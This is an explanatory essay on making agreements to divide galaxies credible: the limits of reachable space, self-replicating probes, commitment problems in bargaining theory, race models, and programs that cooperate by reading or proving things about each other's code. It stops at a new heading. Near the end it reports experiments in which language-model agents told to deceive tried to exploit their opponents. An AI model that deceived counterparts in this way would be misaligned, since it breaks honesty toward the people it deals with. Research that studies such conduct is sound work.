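# Making agreements on cosmic resources credible through AI and rules built into probes

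## What would be divided and what an agreement must prevent

An allocation of cosmic resources is an advance agreement on which party may settle and use which stars or galaxies. No such agreement exists, and no spacecraft has yet reached another star. The idea comes mostly from researchers who study advanced AI and the long-term future. They think machines far more capable than people could solve the engineering problems that now prevent settlement, possibly within this century, and they want the parties to agree on terms before the first spacecraft leave.

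Such an agreement faces a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one cannot trust the other to keep it later. Each party has reason to fear that another will launch first and take more than its share. How justified that fear is depends on how many resources are within reach and how little effort it would take to claim them.

### What lies within reach

The expansion of space limits how much could be divided. Galaxies beyond our own neighbourhood are moving away from us at a growing rate, and a traveller who left today at the speed of light would never reach the most distant of them. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated that this limit is about 16.5 billion light years from Earth, in today's distances. The sphere inside it, which he calls the affectable universe, holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can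 currently observe.

Each year the limit moves inward by about one light year, and about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies cross it for good, a loss of roughly one part in five billion. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, a hundred million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. Slower travellers can reach fewer galaxies to begin with, but they lose nearly the same proportion by waiting. Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush, since a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the craft, or the odds of surviving until launch, by even one part in five billion. That reasoning applies if humanity acts as a single traveller, but one of several competing parties could lose far more than three galaxies by waiting a year if a rival leaves in that time.

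These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion keeps accelerating. Ord acknowledges that some evidence casts doubt on this model. If the acceleration does not last, both the limit and the loss from delay would need recalculating.

Distance also limits what anyone could learn about a breach. A probe that travels at light speed past the halfway mark, a little over 8 billion light years out, can never send word back, because by then the expansion of the universe will keep any signal from reaching Earth. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so if galaxies are spread evenly, about seven eighths of those within reach lie beyond that mark, and no court on Earth could ever learn what happened in them. News from nearer places would arrive late. Light lag, the time a signal takes to arrive at the speed of light, is about 2.5 million years from Andromeda, the nearest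 large galaxy.

An agreement would also have to last a very long time. Even at light speed, travellers would need about 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies open to them, more than twice the present age of the universe. Distant regions would eventually stop needing rules between them. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies together in the Local Group, but in about 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will have carried every other group too far away for any signal to pass. The groups will then be causally disconnected, meaning that they cannot help, harm or take resources from one another.

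### Seed probes

The usual plan for reaching 20 billion galaxies relies on seed probes, small spacecraft that can build copies of themselves and other equipment from material at their destination. Many authors call them von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1940s worked out in theory how a machine could build a copy of itself, including its instructions.

Others applied the idea to spaceflight. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace this to Ronald Bracewell, who in 1963 suggested looking for other civilisations with probes instead of radio signals, and to Michael Arbib, who in 1974 was the first to suggest in the scientific literature that such probes should replicate. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, then sketched a craft that he thought would need space and manufacturing technology about ten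 times better than that of his day. According to Centauri Dreams' *Via Nanotechnology to the Stars* (2005), builders would assemble an enormous fusion-powered ship in orbit around Jupiter and fuel it with helium-3 from the planet's atmosphere. At its destination, the ship would set up an automated factory that would produce a new ship every 500 years. Freitas put a whole generation at about 1,000 years, which would fit a factory that itself takes centuries to build.

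*Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration* (1980) calculates that reproducing probes, despite their slow start, beat single-use ones once a search covers more than 1,000 stars and extends beyond 100 light years.

Nobody has built a seed probe, or any other machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw rock, and the fastest spacecraft so far have travelled at less than a thousandth of the speed of light. The literature contains only arguments that known physics permits such a machine and that sending one would not take much energy.

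### How few launches it would take

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the most detailed of those arguments in *Eternity in six hours*. They make two large assumptions: that people will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that nature does, and that people can automate any task they can perform. Given these assumptions, the plan is as follows.

Automated machinery starts mining Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. It turns the rock and metal into mirrors and collectors, puts them in orbit around the Sun, and uses the extra power to mine faster. Under the paper's assumptions, this takes the whole planet apart in about 31 years and leaves a swarm of collectors that captures a third of the Sun's output. The swarm powers fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, so a probe needs to carry fuel only for braking. Each probe goes straight to its target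 galaxy instead of hopping from star to star, because a distant galaxy is no harder to reach than a near one, apart from a longer coast and a greater risk of hitting dust. To allow for these collisions, the plan calls for two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest.

In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, the working part of the probe is the replicator, which does the copying and weighs 30 grams. They chose that figure partly by analogy with an acorn, which can weigh a gram and still grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The table gives their results for three braking engines. The last column shows how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to the launchers to send probes to every galaxy in reach.

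| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking engine | Mass of each probe | Farthest reach, in today's distances | Bright galaxies in reach | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | nuclear fission | 35 tons | about 4 billion light years | 116 million | about 30 minutes |
| 80% | nuclear fusion | 15 tons | about 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | antimatter | 5 kilograms | about 13 billion light years | 4.1 billion | about 2.3 hours |

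The galaxy counts differ from Ord's because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. The distances differ because their probes coast the whole way and lose speed to the expansion of space, whereas Ord assumes that a craft stops now and then to accelerate again. At half the speed of light, re-accelerating roughly doubles how far a craft gets.

The launch times are much less certain than the distances. When Armstrong and Sandberg repeated their calculation with a replicator of 500 tons, the weight of Freitas's design, the launch time rose from six hours to 11,400 years. Nobody knows how much a real replicator would weigh, between an acorn and 500 tons. Armstrong and Sandberg also call the efficiency they assume for the fission engine perhaps the least conservative of their estimates.

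For an agreement, though, the energy needed to reach one galaxy matters more than the energy needed to reach them all. Launching a single 15-ton probe at 80% of light speed would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ joules, including losses in the launcher. That is nearly five years of humanity's present energy use, at Ord's figure of 12 trillion watts. A swarm around the Sun would produce that much in about fourteen millionths of a second. Any party with enough energy to take part in the division would therefore have enough to cheat.

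One arrival could then be enough to take a galaxy. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, and a population of probes that starts with one and keeps doubling passes that number after 38 doublings. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a faster spread. The first probe to arrive would dismantle a planet, as the machinery did with Mercury, build its own swarm of collectors, and send probes to almost every other star at nearly the same time. They estimate that two or three generations of replicators would take nearly every star, with most of the time spent on travel. How much a party ends up holding would therefore depend very little on how many probes it launches.

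### What an allocation could look like

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a worked example of dividing space. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people in nearly every field, until 2040, and humanity then turns to space. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover the division of space. The team kept it out of the main text for fear that policymakers in Washington would balk at auctions of galaxies, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text.

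In outline, everyone would receive a claim on part of the cosmos and could later sell it. One commenter on *ai 2040 plan a*, the project's announcement on the Alignment Forum, put the expected size of each person's claim at a ten-billionth of everything within reach, which on Ord's count would be about two galaxies. The essay *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, which objects to the scheme, describes a waiting period before anyone may sell and a possible release in stages, with 10% of resources now, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on. Staged release would lose almost no galaxies, since a thousand years of delay puts only about one part in five million out of reach. But it would be difficult for the parties, because most of the cosmos would have no owner for centuries and everyone would have to leave it alone.

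Such a claim is a title held on Earth to a place its holder may not reach for billions of years. It has value only if nobody else's probe gets there first.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the basic international law on space, bars states from appropriating any part of outer space. It has no inspectors or police of its own and relies on governments to consult one another, which cannot work when a question and its answer take millions of years.

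### The breaches to prevent and the devices proposed

A party could break an allocation by launching a probe while others are still negotiating or waiting out an agreed delay. At equal speeds, that probe would arrive before any launched later. If conditions turn out to be defence-dominant, meaning that holding a star system requires far fewer resources than taking it by force, whoever arrives first keeps the system.

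A party could also leave on the agreed date but settle outside its share. Its probe might go directly to a neighbour's galaxy, or settle its own galaxy as agreed and then send copies to a neighbour's. Either trespass would happen millions or billions of light years from anyone who could object.

The hardest breach to guard against would come from people or machines that never made the promise. A party might keep its word, but its descendants might break it a million years later. Every settled star would give its inhabitants about as much power as the Sun gave the first launchers, so each colony would become a new launch site. Ord warns that over such spans a civilisation's values may drift until its original aims are lost. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a proposal from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that even if any one star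 system is very unlikely to go wrong, some among so many certainly will. If the chance were one in a billion for each star, a galaxy the size of the Milky Way would still produce about 250 violators.

Writers have proposed four ways to prevent these breaches. The parties could act through AI systems that can examine one another's workings, so that each side could check a commitment before relying on it. They could jointly build a treaty AI, a system they all accept as the one to verify, judge or enforce the terms. They could give every seed probe a settlement rule, a built-in instruction that limits where it and its copies may settle. Or they could equip every probe with a nightwatchman AI, a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of universal rules in whatever system the probe settles.

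## Why a promise not to race is hard to keep

An agreement not to race could fail even if nobody were greedy or misinformed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from a puzzle about ordinary wars. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war ends in. Some wars begin because one side misrepresents its strength or resolve in the hope of a better deal. Others come from commitment problems, which can arise even when the sides know everything about each other.

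Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, they may still fail to keep the peace, because neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Dealing with each other for years would not help, because whoever is shot dead cannot retaliate.

He also put this into a formula. Two states dispute a prize worth 1. State A wins a war with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if it strikes second, and war costs them C_A and C_B. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least p_f − C_A, and B only if A's share is at most p_s + C_B. No share satisfies both when p_f − p_s is greater than C_A + C_B. If each side's cost is 0.1 and striking first raises A's chances from 45% to 55%, both will keep the peace if A's share is between 0.45 and 0.55.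 If striking first raises them from 20% to 80%, A will insist on at least 0.7, but B will let it have at most 0.3.

Fearon doubted that this extreme case had caused many wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought a first-strike advantage mostly made other quarrels harder to settle. This is less reassuring for space, because parties that had just built their first launchers would not have lived at peace with them for years.

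Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, looked for what Fearon's cases have in common and found it in large, rapid shifts of power. A side that is weak now but expects to be strong can buy off its rival only by promising generous terms later. Once strong, it will want to go back on them. The rival foresees this and uses its strength while it still has the chance. Powell's condition for a breakdown is

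δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where B is the value of everything there is to divide, M₁ and M₂ are what each side could lock in for itself by force, t is the present period, and δ is the weight a side gives to the next period relative to this one. The left side measures how fast side 1 is gaining, and the right side measures what the two would save by not fighting. For patient states facing a single shift in military power, this reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, an expected shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough to bring it on.

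Launching a probe locks in a share of cosmic resources. A radio signal telling the probe to turn back could overtake it, but the kind of probe Armstrong and Sandberg describe carries only enough fuel to brake at its destination. Power could also shift very quickly among parties able to launch. In their plan, solar collectors power the building of more collectors, so a party that started a few doublings ahead would soon be many times stronger than its rival. It could promise to respect an equal division, but nothing would hold it to this later, so the rival would do better to launch before the gap opened.

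Handing out whole galaxies instead of splitting them would not help either. Powell showed that when a prize cannot be divided, both sides would still do better to draw lots than to fight at the same odds. But the loser may refuse to accept the draw, and here the loser could launch probes anyway.

### How a race would run

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled what happens when nobody makes or keeps such a promise. Colonists send "seeds" from star to star, and the first seed to land on a star keeps it. Hanson assumed that nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, because he could not see how anyone would do so against seeds travelling at a large fraction of light speed. The colonists differ in what they value, and those who value staying in front end up there.

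At the very front, only one of the seeds that a colony sends out survives, on average, to found another colony. If more than one survived, some descendants could trade some growth for speed, pull ahead and become the new front. Hanson compared the outcome to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists at the front would use what they found to launch the next wave, and those who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations.

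This result requires many generations, colonies free to go their own way, and enough variety among them for selection to act on. In later work, Hanson (2008) made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The need for many generations also limits how far the result applies to the settlement of galaxies. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) pointed out that when probes fly straight to distant galaxies, settlement takes only a few generations, so selection has little time to act.

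He therefore studied a simpler race, between two groups that start from the same place at the same time. If each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources takes everything. It sends probes of the same mass to the same destinations and uses its extra energy to make them faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few good targets and send faster probes there, but this can work only if the richer group doesn't know about it, because otherwise the richer group would do the same and still win.

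A head start matters less while engines are still improving. A probe that leaves d years late at speed v₂ overtakes one that left on time at the slower speed v₁ if the distance times (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) exceeds d. Over a billion light years, a speed advantage of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. A cheat who sent a probe to Andromeda at 80% of light speed would lose to a rival who launched at 99% any time in the next 600,000 years or so. Waiting is then sensible, and a promise to wait is easy to keep.

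A promise not to race becomes hard to keep as probe speeds approach their limit. Collisions with dust and the heat from hitting thin gas limit how fast a probe can go. Once both sides can reach that speed, a probe launched later can never catch up. Sandberg expected rational groups to wait until their technology was about as good as it would get, at which point the richer one wins. The poorer group can see that coming, so it has a motive to launch early and in secret. This is Powell's shift of power again, except that here the weaker party is tempted to move first.

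Sandberg also found that the nearest stars matter more than their number suggests. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe at 83% of light speed to a target 200 light years away, and it arrives after 240 years. A second group can reach only 55% of light speed and would need 361 years. If it first settles nearby stars and pools their energy for one fast launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It wins only if it gathers energy for between 7 and 40 years. Powell describes the same problem on Earth, where ceding territory that makes its holder stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, weakens a state's position in the next round of bargaining. An agreement that gave one party more of the nearby stars could undermine its own terms for the distant ones.

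### What it takes to deter a single breach

Whether a party keeps its word in a race that happens only once can be worked out from four numbers. Suppose that two parties have agreed to split everything evenly, so that each has a share s = 0.5. If one cheats and the other finds out too late, the cheat ends up with g = 0.9. If the other finds out in time to respond, the cheat ends up with x = 0.2. Let p be the chance of being caught in time. Cheating is then worth (1 − p)g + px on average, and a party that cares only about its share will keep the agreement if

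s ≥ (1 − p)g + px

With these figures, p must be at least 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The figures are invented, but the formula helps compare remedies. Better inspection raises p, and a smaller head start lowers g. If cheating brought only 0.6, a 25% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it.

The penalty matters as much as the inspection. If the others could take everything from a cheat, so that x = 0, the required chance of detection falls to 0.44. If they could only push it back to 0.4, the chance rises to 0.8. If a caught cheat could still keep its original half, only certain detection would deter it. Discovery is "in time" only if the others can still do something about the breach, so finding out a thousand years after the launch may be no better than never finding out.

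Suspicion makes the promise even harder to keep. The calculation above assumes that a party which keeps its word gets its full half. Suppose instead that it thinks the other side has a 10% chance of cheating successfully, which would leave the honest party with 0.1. Honesty is then worth 0.46 on average, and if the payoff from cheating is unchanged, the chance of being caught needed to deter cheating rises to about 0.63. Two parties who are each willing to keep the agreement could therefore both break it because neither is sure of the other.

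### Punishment that arrives millions of years late

On Earth, people often keep agreements even when no court enforces them, because they expect to deal with each other again. Once both sides had settled, they might also have an ongoing relationship to protect. Game theorists model such relationships as repeated games. In a simple example, each side earns R = 3 a year if both cooperate and P = 1 if neither does, while a side that cheats a cooperating partner earns T = 5. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, each side cooperates until it learns that the other has cheated, then never cooperates again.

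Distance changes the sum. If news takes L years to arrive, a cheat earns 5 a year for L years and 1 a year after that, compared with 3 a year for keeping the deal. Let δ be the weight that a party gives to next year relative to this year. Cooperation then holds only if

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs the right side is one half, so what happens after the news arrives must count for at least half as much as what happens now. For Andromeda, where L is 2.5 million years, the yearly discount rate must be below about 3 in 10 million. A party that discounted the future by 1% a year could sustain such a deal only with partners less than about 69 light years away.

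Reducing the gain from cheating helps surprisingly little. If cheating earned 3.1 a year instead of 5, the permitted rate would rise only to about 12 in 10 million. The permitted rate halves if the punishment is itself a signal or shipment that has to travel back, because the cheater is then safe for a round trip of 5 million years instead of a single crossing.

The discount rate includes impatience and any yearly chance that a party will be destroyed or stop caring about the deal. A rate of 3 in 10 million implies an expected life of about 3.6 million years with values intact, and our species has existed for perhaps a tenth of that. A civilisation of very stable machines might manage it. The expansion of space would not prevent this, since it puts so few galaxies out of reach each year. But no amount of patience is enough to sustain a promise about galaxies so far away that news of a breach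 could never return.

Forethought illustrates the problem with a trade between Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, which Andy values. In return, Andy agrees to run copies of Earl on his computers. Earl would struggle even to check that Andy was doing this, because from space a computer running Earl probably looks much like a computer running hedonium. If Earl learns two million years later that there are no copies, he can stop immediately, but Andy will already have had two million years of hedonium without giving anything in return. Andy's other trading partners may take even longer to learn that he cheated, so his reputation does not protect them either.

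In the trade, Earl has something to withhold, but once a trespasser has settled a galaxy, others have nothing comparable to withhold. Settlement is therefore more like the gunslingers' quarrel than a repeated game. Someone would have to take the galaxy back, and Forethought doubts that anyone would, since the expedition would be difficult and use a lot of resources, and every neighbour would rather stay at home and strengthen its own defences. It concludes that enforcement must be local, which is why the probe would carry the enforcer.

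Forethought also cites an estimate by the writer Kevin Kohler that past empires held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A signal takes 17 times as long to reach even the nearest star, and ten million times as long to reach Andromeda. Nobody knows how quickly cohesion breaks down as the delay grows, and Kohler's estimate concerns rulers governing colonies, which may be harder than two equals keeping a bargain. The delay to Andromeda is so long that this difference hardly matters there, though it might for nearby stars.

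### Whether the first to arrive could keep what it took

How much a cheat gains depends partly on whether anyone could drive it out. Some argue that nobody could, because attacking between galaxies is too difficult. In a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin described the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two equally advanced civilisations, each controlling a whole galaxy. Under known physics, an attacker has three main weapons, each with a weakness. Lasers give no warning, but the attacker has to predict where the target will be millions of years later. Projectiles travelling close to light speed can correct their course, but defenders can see them coming and move slightly out of the way. Invasion ships have to slow down before they arrive.

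Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge's explanation of why slowing down takes so much energy. An attacker can build huge launchers at home but cannot count on any equipment at the destination, so its ships must carry their braking fuel, and it must use energy to accelerate that fuel too. By Sandberg's formula, a ship travelling at 99.5% of light speed must set out with about 20 times the mass it delivers if its engine is perfect, and far more if it uses a fusion engine. Settlers must also carry braking fuel, but they may need to deliver only a few grams of replicator, while an invader must deliver enough to beat a defender with a whole galaxy's industry.

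Sandberg adds that a defender about to lose could destroy its own resources, so the attacker would spend resources on the attack and gain none. This threat deters an invader who wants the resources, but not one who only wants the defender gone.

Defence may be harder than this picture suggests. The most efficient structures for using a star's energy may be too large and delicate to dodge, so a civilisation that wanted to be safe would have to build less efficient ones. Something approaching at almost light speed arrives soon after the light that reveals it, so a defender has little time to react unless it has sensors far out along the path. Early rivals around the Sun would also lack the protection that distance gives galaxies. Against some dangers, no defence would work. Forethought cites a list by Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, of ways one reckless civilisation might ruin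 the others. One is vacuum decay, in which a bubble expanding at light speed would destroy all the particles in its path. Damon Binder, whom Forethought also cites, puts the chance that anyone could ever trigger this on purpose at about 25%.

A promise to wait is no easier to keep if defence has the advantage than if attack does. If defence has the advantage, one early launch could bring a gain that nobody could ever reverse by force. In the formula for a single breach, g is then high, and x is low only if the others act before the probe arrives. If attack has the advantage, a trespasser might lose its galaxy, but so might the rightful owner. Each party would then want an early start for the energy and industry it brings, and would have to fear the first strike that Fearon described.

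The balance could also change within a single galaxy. A probe that has just landed is almost defenceless, whatever the balance between mature civilisations. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that a newcomer would need about 40 years to put a system's resources to use. If the rightful owner's probe arrived within that time, it might still have a chance against a trespasser. At equal speeds, the owner would lose that chance if the trespasser launched a century early.

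### How much a race would waste

Enforcement would matter less if racing wasted little, at least to an observer who did not care which party ended up with which galaxies. Sandberg's figures support the idea that racing would waste little. The mass of one solar system, turned entirely into energy, could send about 540 billion tons of probes at 96% of light speed to every star in a supercluster of 10¹⁵ stars. Faster launches require harvesting a larger region, but its radius grows only with the cube root of the energy each probe needs. Even at the extreme speeds where the universe's faint background radiation would begin to damage a probe, the radius would be only 464 times the one needed for launches at 87% of light speed. Extra energy gives no benefit beyond the ceiling on speed, so a race would leave nearly all resources unused.

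An exception arises when both sides have reached the ceiling. Each can then improve its chances only by sending more probes, which could use up any amount of material. Forethought considers the scale of this waste unclear, since nobody knows how feasible it would be to harvest most of a star's energy quickly for launches.

Low waste also makes the promise harder to keep. Under both Fearon's and Powell's conditions, peace is worth keeping because fighting is destructive. If an early launch destroys almost nothing, d is close to zero, and almost any expected shift of power is enough to set off a race. The parties would lose little in total, but one of them might end up with a tenth of the cosmos instead of half. The winners would tend to be those most willing to break their word or, as Forethought fears, those with "locust" value systems, who care only about acquiring and consuming.

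Settlers could waste far more after settlement than during the race. Sandberg argues that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. Settlers who feared that a neighbour would take their resources would have a reason to use them early. Sandberg found that racing itself would waste little, but he warned that the waste could still be enormous if settlers set out with bad ground rules, or none. Once they are far apart, nobody can make them coordinate.

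## Agreements between parties who can read each other's AI systems

Fearon's gunslingers fail to keep the peace because neither can show the other that he means his promise. Parties that act through computer programs could do better, because each could give the other the program that decides when it launches. That program could make its restraint depend on what the other program would do.

People already make some promises in this conditional form. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on such devices, gives the example of legal contracts, in which each side agrees to honour the terms if the other does. A program could carry out the condition itself, without the court needed to enforce a contract.

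### A program that waits only for its own copy

Tennenholtz (2004) worked this out in *Program Equilibrium* for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game theory example in which each of two sides gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. The choice between launching probes early and waiting for an agreed date can take the same form. The table gives one party's share of the resources, using invented figures that assume a race would waste a fifth of the total.

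| | The other party waits | The other party launches |
|---|---|---|
| This party waits | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| This party launches | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Launching pays better in both columns, so both parties launch and get 0.4 each, although both could have had 0.5.

Suppose each party submits a program to a shared computer that lets each program read the other before acting. Tennenholtz's program, applied to launches, compares the two texts, then waits if they are identical and launches if they differ. He took the idea from John von Neumann, who had pointed out that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

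If both parties submit this program, the texts match, so both wait and each gets 0.5. If one party submits anything else, the texts differ and the other party's program launches. The party that switched then gets 0.4 if it launches or 0.1 if it waits, both less than 0.5. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, meaning a pair of programs where neither party can gain by replacing its own. The response to a breach comes at the same moment as the breach, so punishment does not have to cross any distance.

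The method extends to any number of parties. Each program compares every other program with its own text, and if one party's program differs, the others act to leave that party as badly off as they can. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others treated it this way. In the launch example that minimum is 0.4, since a party can always launch, so an even split and a split of 0.58 to 0.42 are both possible equilibria. Showing each other programs makes a peaceful outcome possible but does not guarantee it, because a race is also an equilibrium. A party facing a program that always launches can do no better than launch too.

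### From matching text to proof

Exact matching breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs that differ only by a comment, a note for human readers that has no effect when the program runs. Because their texts don't match, each program treats the other as having cheated. Two governments would have to agree on every character of the code, and if one later corrected a spelling mistake in it, both would launch. Each party could instead keep a list of acceptable programs, but people would have to write the list in advance, and any program missing from it would still set off a race.

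Each program could also run a copy of the other to see what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other simulating each other and never finish. Giving each program a small random chance of waiting without running the simulation solves this. If the chance is 5%, the chain ends after 20 steps on average, but the program also waits 5% of the time when the other party always launches. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study such programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* and find them relatively robust, because they treat two programs that act the same way alike, however those programs are written.

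A third route relies on mathematical proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that will defect.

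It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each will wait only if it can prove that the other will wait, so they may seem stuck. The answer follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. A system can therefore prove such a sentence only about statements that it can already prove.

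The argument runs as follows. Let A be the statement that the first program waits, and B the statement that the second one does.

1. The second program waits if it finds a proof of A. So if A is provable, B is true.
2. The first program waits if it finds a proof of B. So if B is provable, A is true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
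4. Step 3 has exactly the form that Löb's theorem requires, so the system can prove "A and B".

Each program therefore finds a proof that the other will wait, and both wait. Mutual launching seemed just as consistent at first, but FairBot launches only when its search for a proof fails, and here the search succeeds. The two programs don't need to share source code, a programming language or even a proof system, so two rival governments could each write their own.

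Barasz and colleagues regard FairBot as too soft because it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. They prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. Two PrudentBots cooperate, and so do a PrudentBot and a FairBot, but PrudentBot exploits the unconditional cooperator. Parties to a treaty on space might well choose FairBot, because PrudentBot would launch against a party that had committed to waiting unconditionally.

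All this assumes that the programs have time to search. A practical version would look only at proofs up to some length, and the theorem still holds if the limit is high enough. But *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls even this finite search computationally impractical. The paper also notes that the method may miss programs that wait only because their own search found no proof. Proving that no short proof exists may take longer than the search did, and nobody knows how much longer, so a proof-based program might launch against a partner that was going to wait.

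### Sharing secrets only with a party that cannot misuse them

Fearon's other explanation for war was that sides misrepresent their strength. Letting a rival read one's AI systems would remove doubt about one's strength, but it might also show the rival where to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate the dilemma with two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first offers a split without knowing whether the second's army is weak or strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and the second country goes to war if its army is strong.

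The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. As long as the first country has to guess, it will not risk a surprise attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Once it knows, attacking is worthwhile. So the second country, though strong, keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though both could have avoided it by being open.

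DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is a program that reveals its owner's secrets only to a program that has bound itself to do the same and then carry out the agreed terms. It reveals nothing to any other program and treats it as harshly as possible. They prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves each party, given what it privately knows, no worse off than under that treatment. These outcomes include all those in which nothing is wasted. Their first version, like Tennenholtz's, recognises only particular programs, so they also built a version in which programs simulate each other and no party can gain more than a tiny amount by switching to a different program.

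A party might want to prove how fast its probes can fly, or how many launchers it has, without revealing where the launchers are. Conditional disclosure would allow this if, as the theorem assumes, parties can withhold private information but cannot fake it. The rival's program would also have to control everything the rival does with the information. The protection would fail if the program waited as promised but passed a launcher's location to its own side's generals. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack these abilities.

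### Experiments with programs and models that read each other

For a long time, the evidence on whether such agreements work in practice was discouraging. In a 2013 tournament, entrants submitted programs that could read each other's source code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

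Language models have since made reading code much easier. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the source code of 239 programs that play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. They removed comments and replaced descriptive names so that models could not simply recognise well-known strategies. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when every name in the code was a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that act partly at random.

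The earlier formula for deterring a single breach gives a rough estimate of how accurate a reader must be. Let p be the chance that the other party sees through a cheat's disguised program and launches in response. In the launch example, a caught cheat still gets 0.4, so p must be at least 0.8, and an 88% reader would be good enough. But if racing wasted only 2%, which is closer to Sandberg's figures, a race would leave each party with 0.49 and p would have to be about 0.98, too high for that reader. The people who wrote the 239 programs were also not trying to fool a reader, as a cheat would be. But the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

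Misreading an honest program is dangerous too. If each party had a 12% chance of mistaking the other's honest program for a cheating one, and launched whenever it made that mistake, at least one would launch about 23% of the time.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write the programs. Agents built on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, played ten games of ten rounds each, with ten runs of each pairing. Before every game, the agents could read their opponent's previous code, and they rewrote their own in response. Some agents aimed to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents but did not score substantially more than them. The honest agents lost a little to both other types. Programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterwards, when there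 was a record of past behaviour. Parties deciding whether to launch probes would have no such record.

The researchers then calculated which type would spread through a population whose members imitate the more successful types, and the result depended on the game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, honest and deceptive populations were both stable. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the pure score-maximisers drove out both other types.

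Glass wrote nine strategies in plain English instead of code. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each pair and decided whether the first player, following its strategy, would split a sum of money with the second or keep it all. The strategy that shares with anyone who would share with it did best, always sharing came second to last, and always taking came last. In Glass's game, however, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one, because each extra unit of money counts for less than the one before. In the launch example, a party gains 0.4 from the other's waiting and loses 0.4 by waiting itself, so restraint requires a much larger sacrifice relative to its benefit. The model also carried out the same text that the other side had read, so no player could show one strategy and follow another.

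### Whether the code on display is the code in charge

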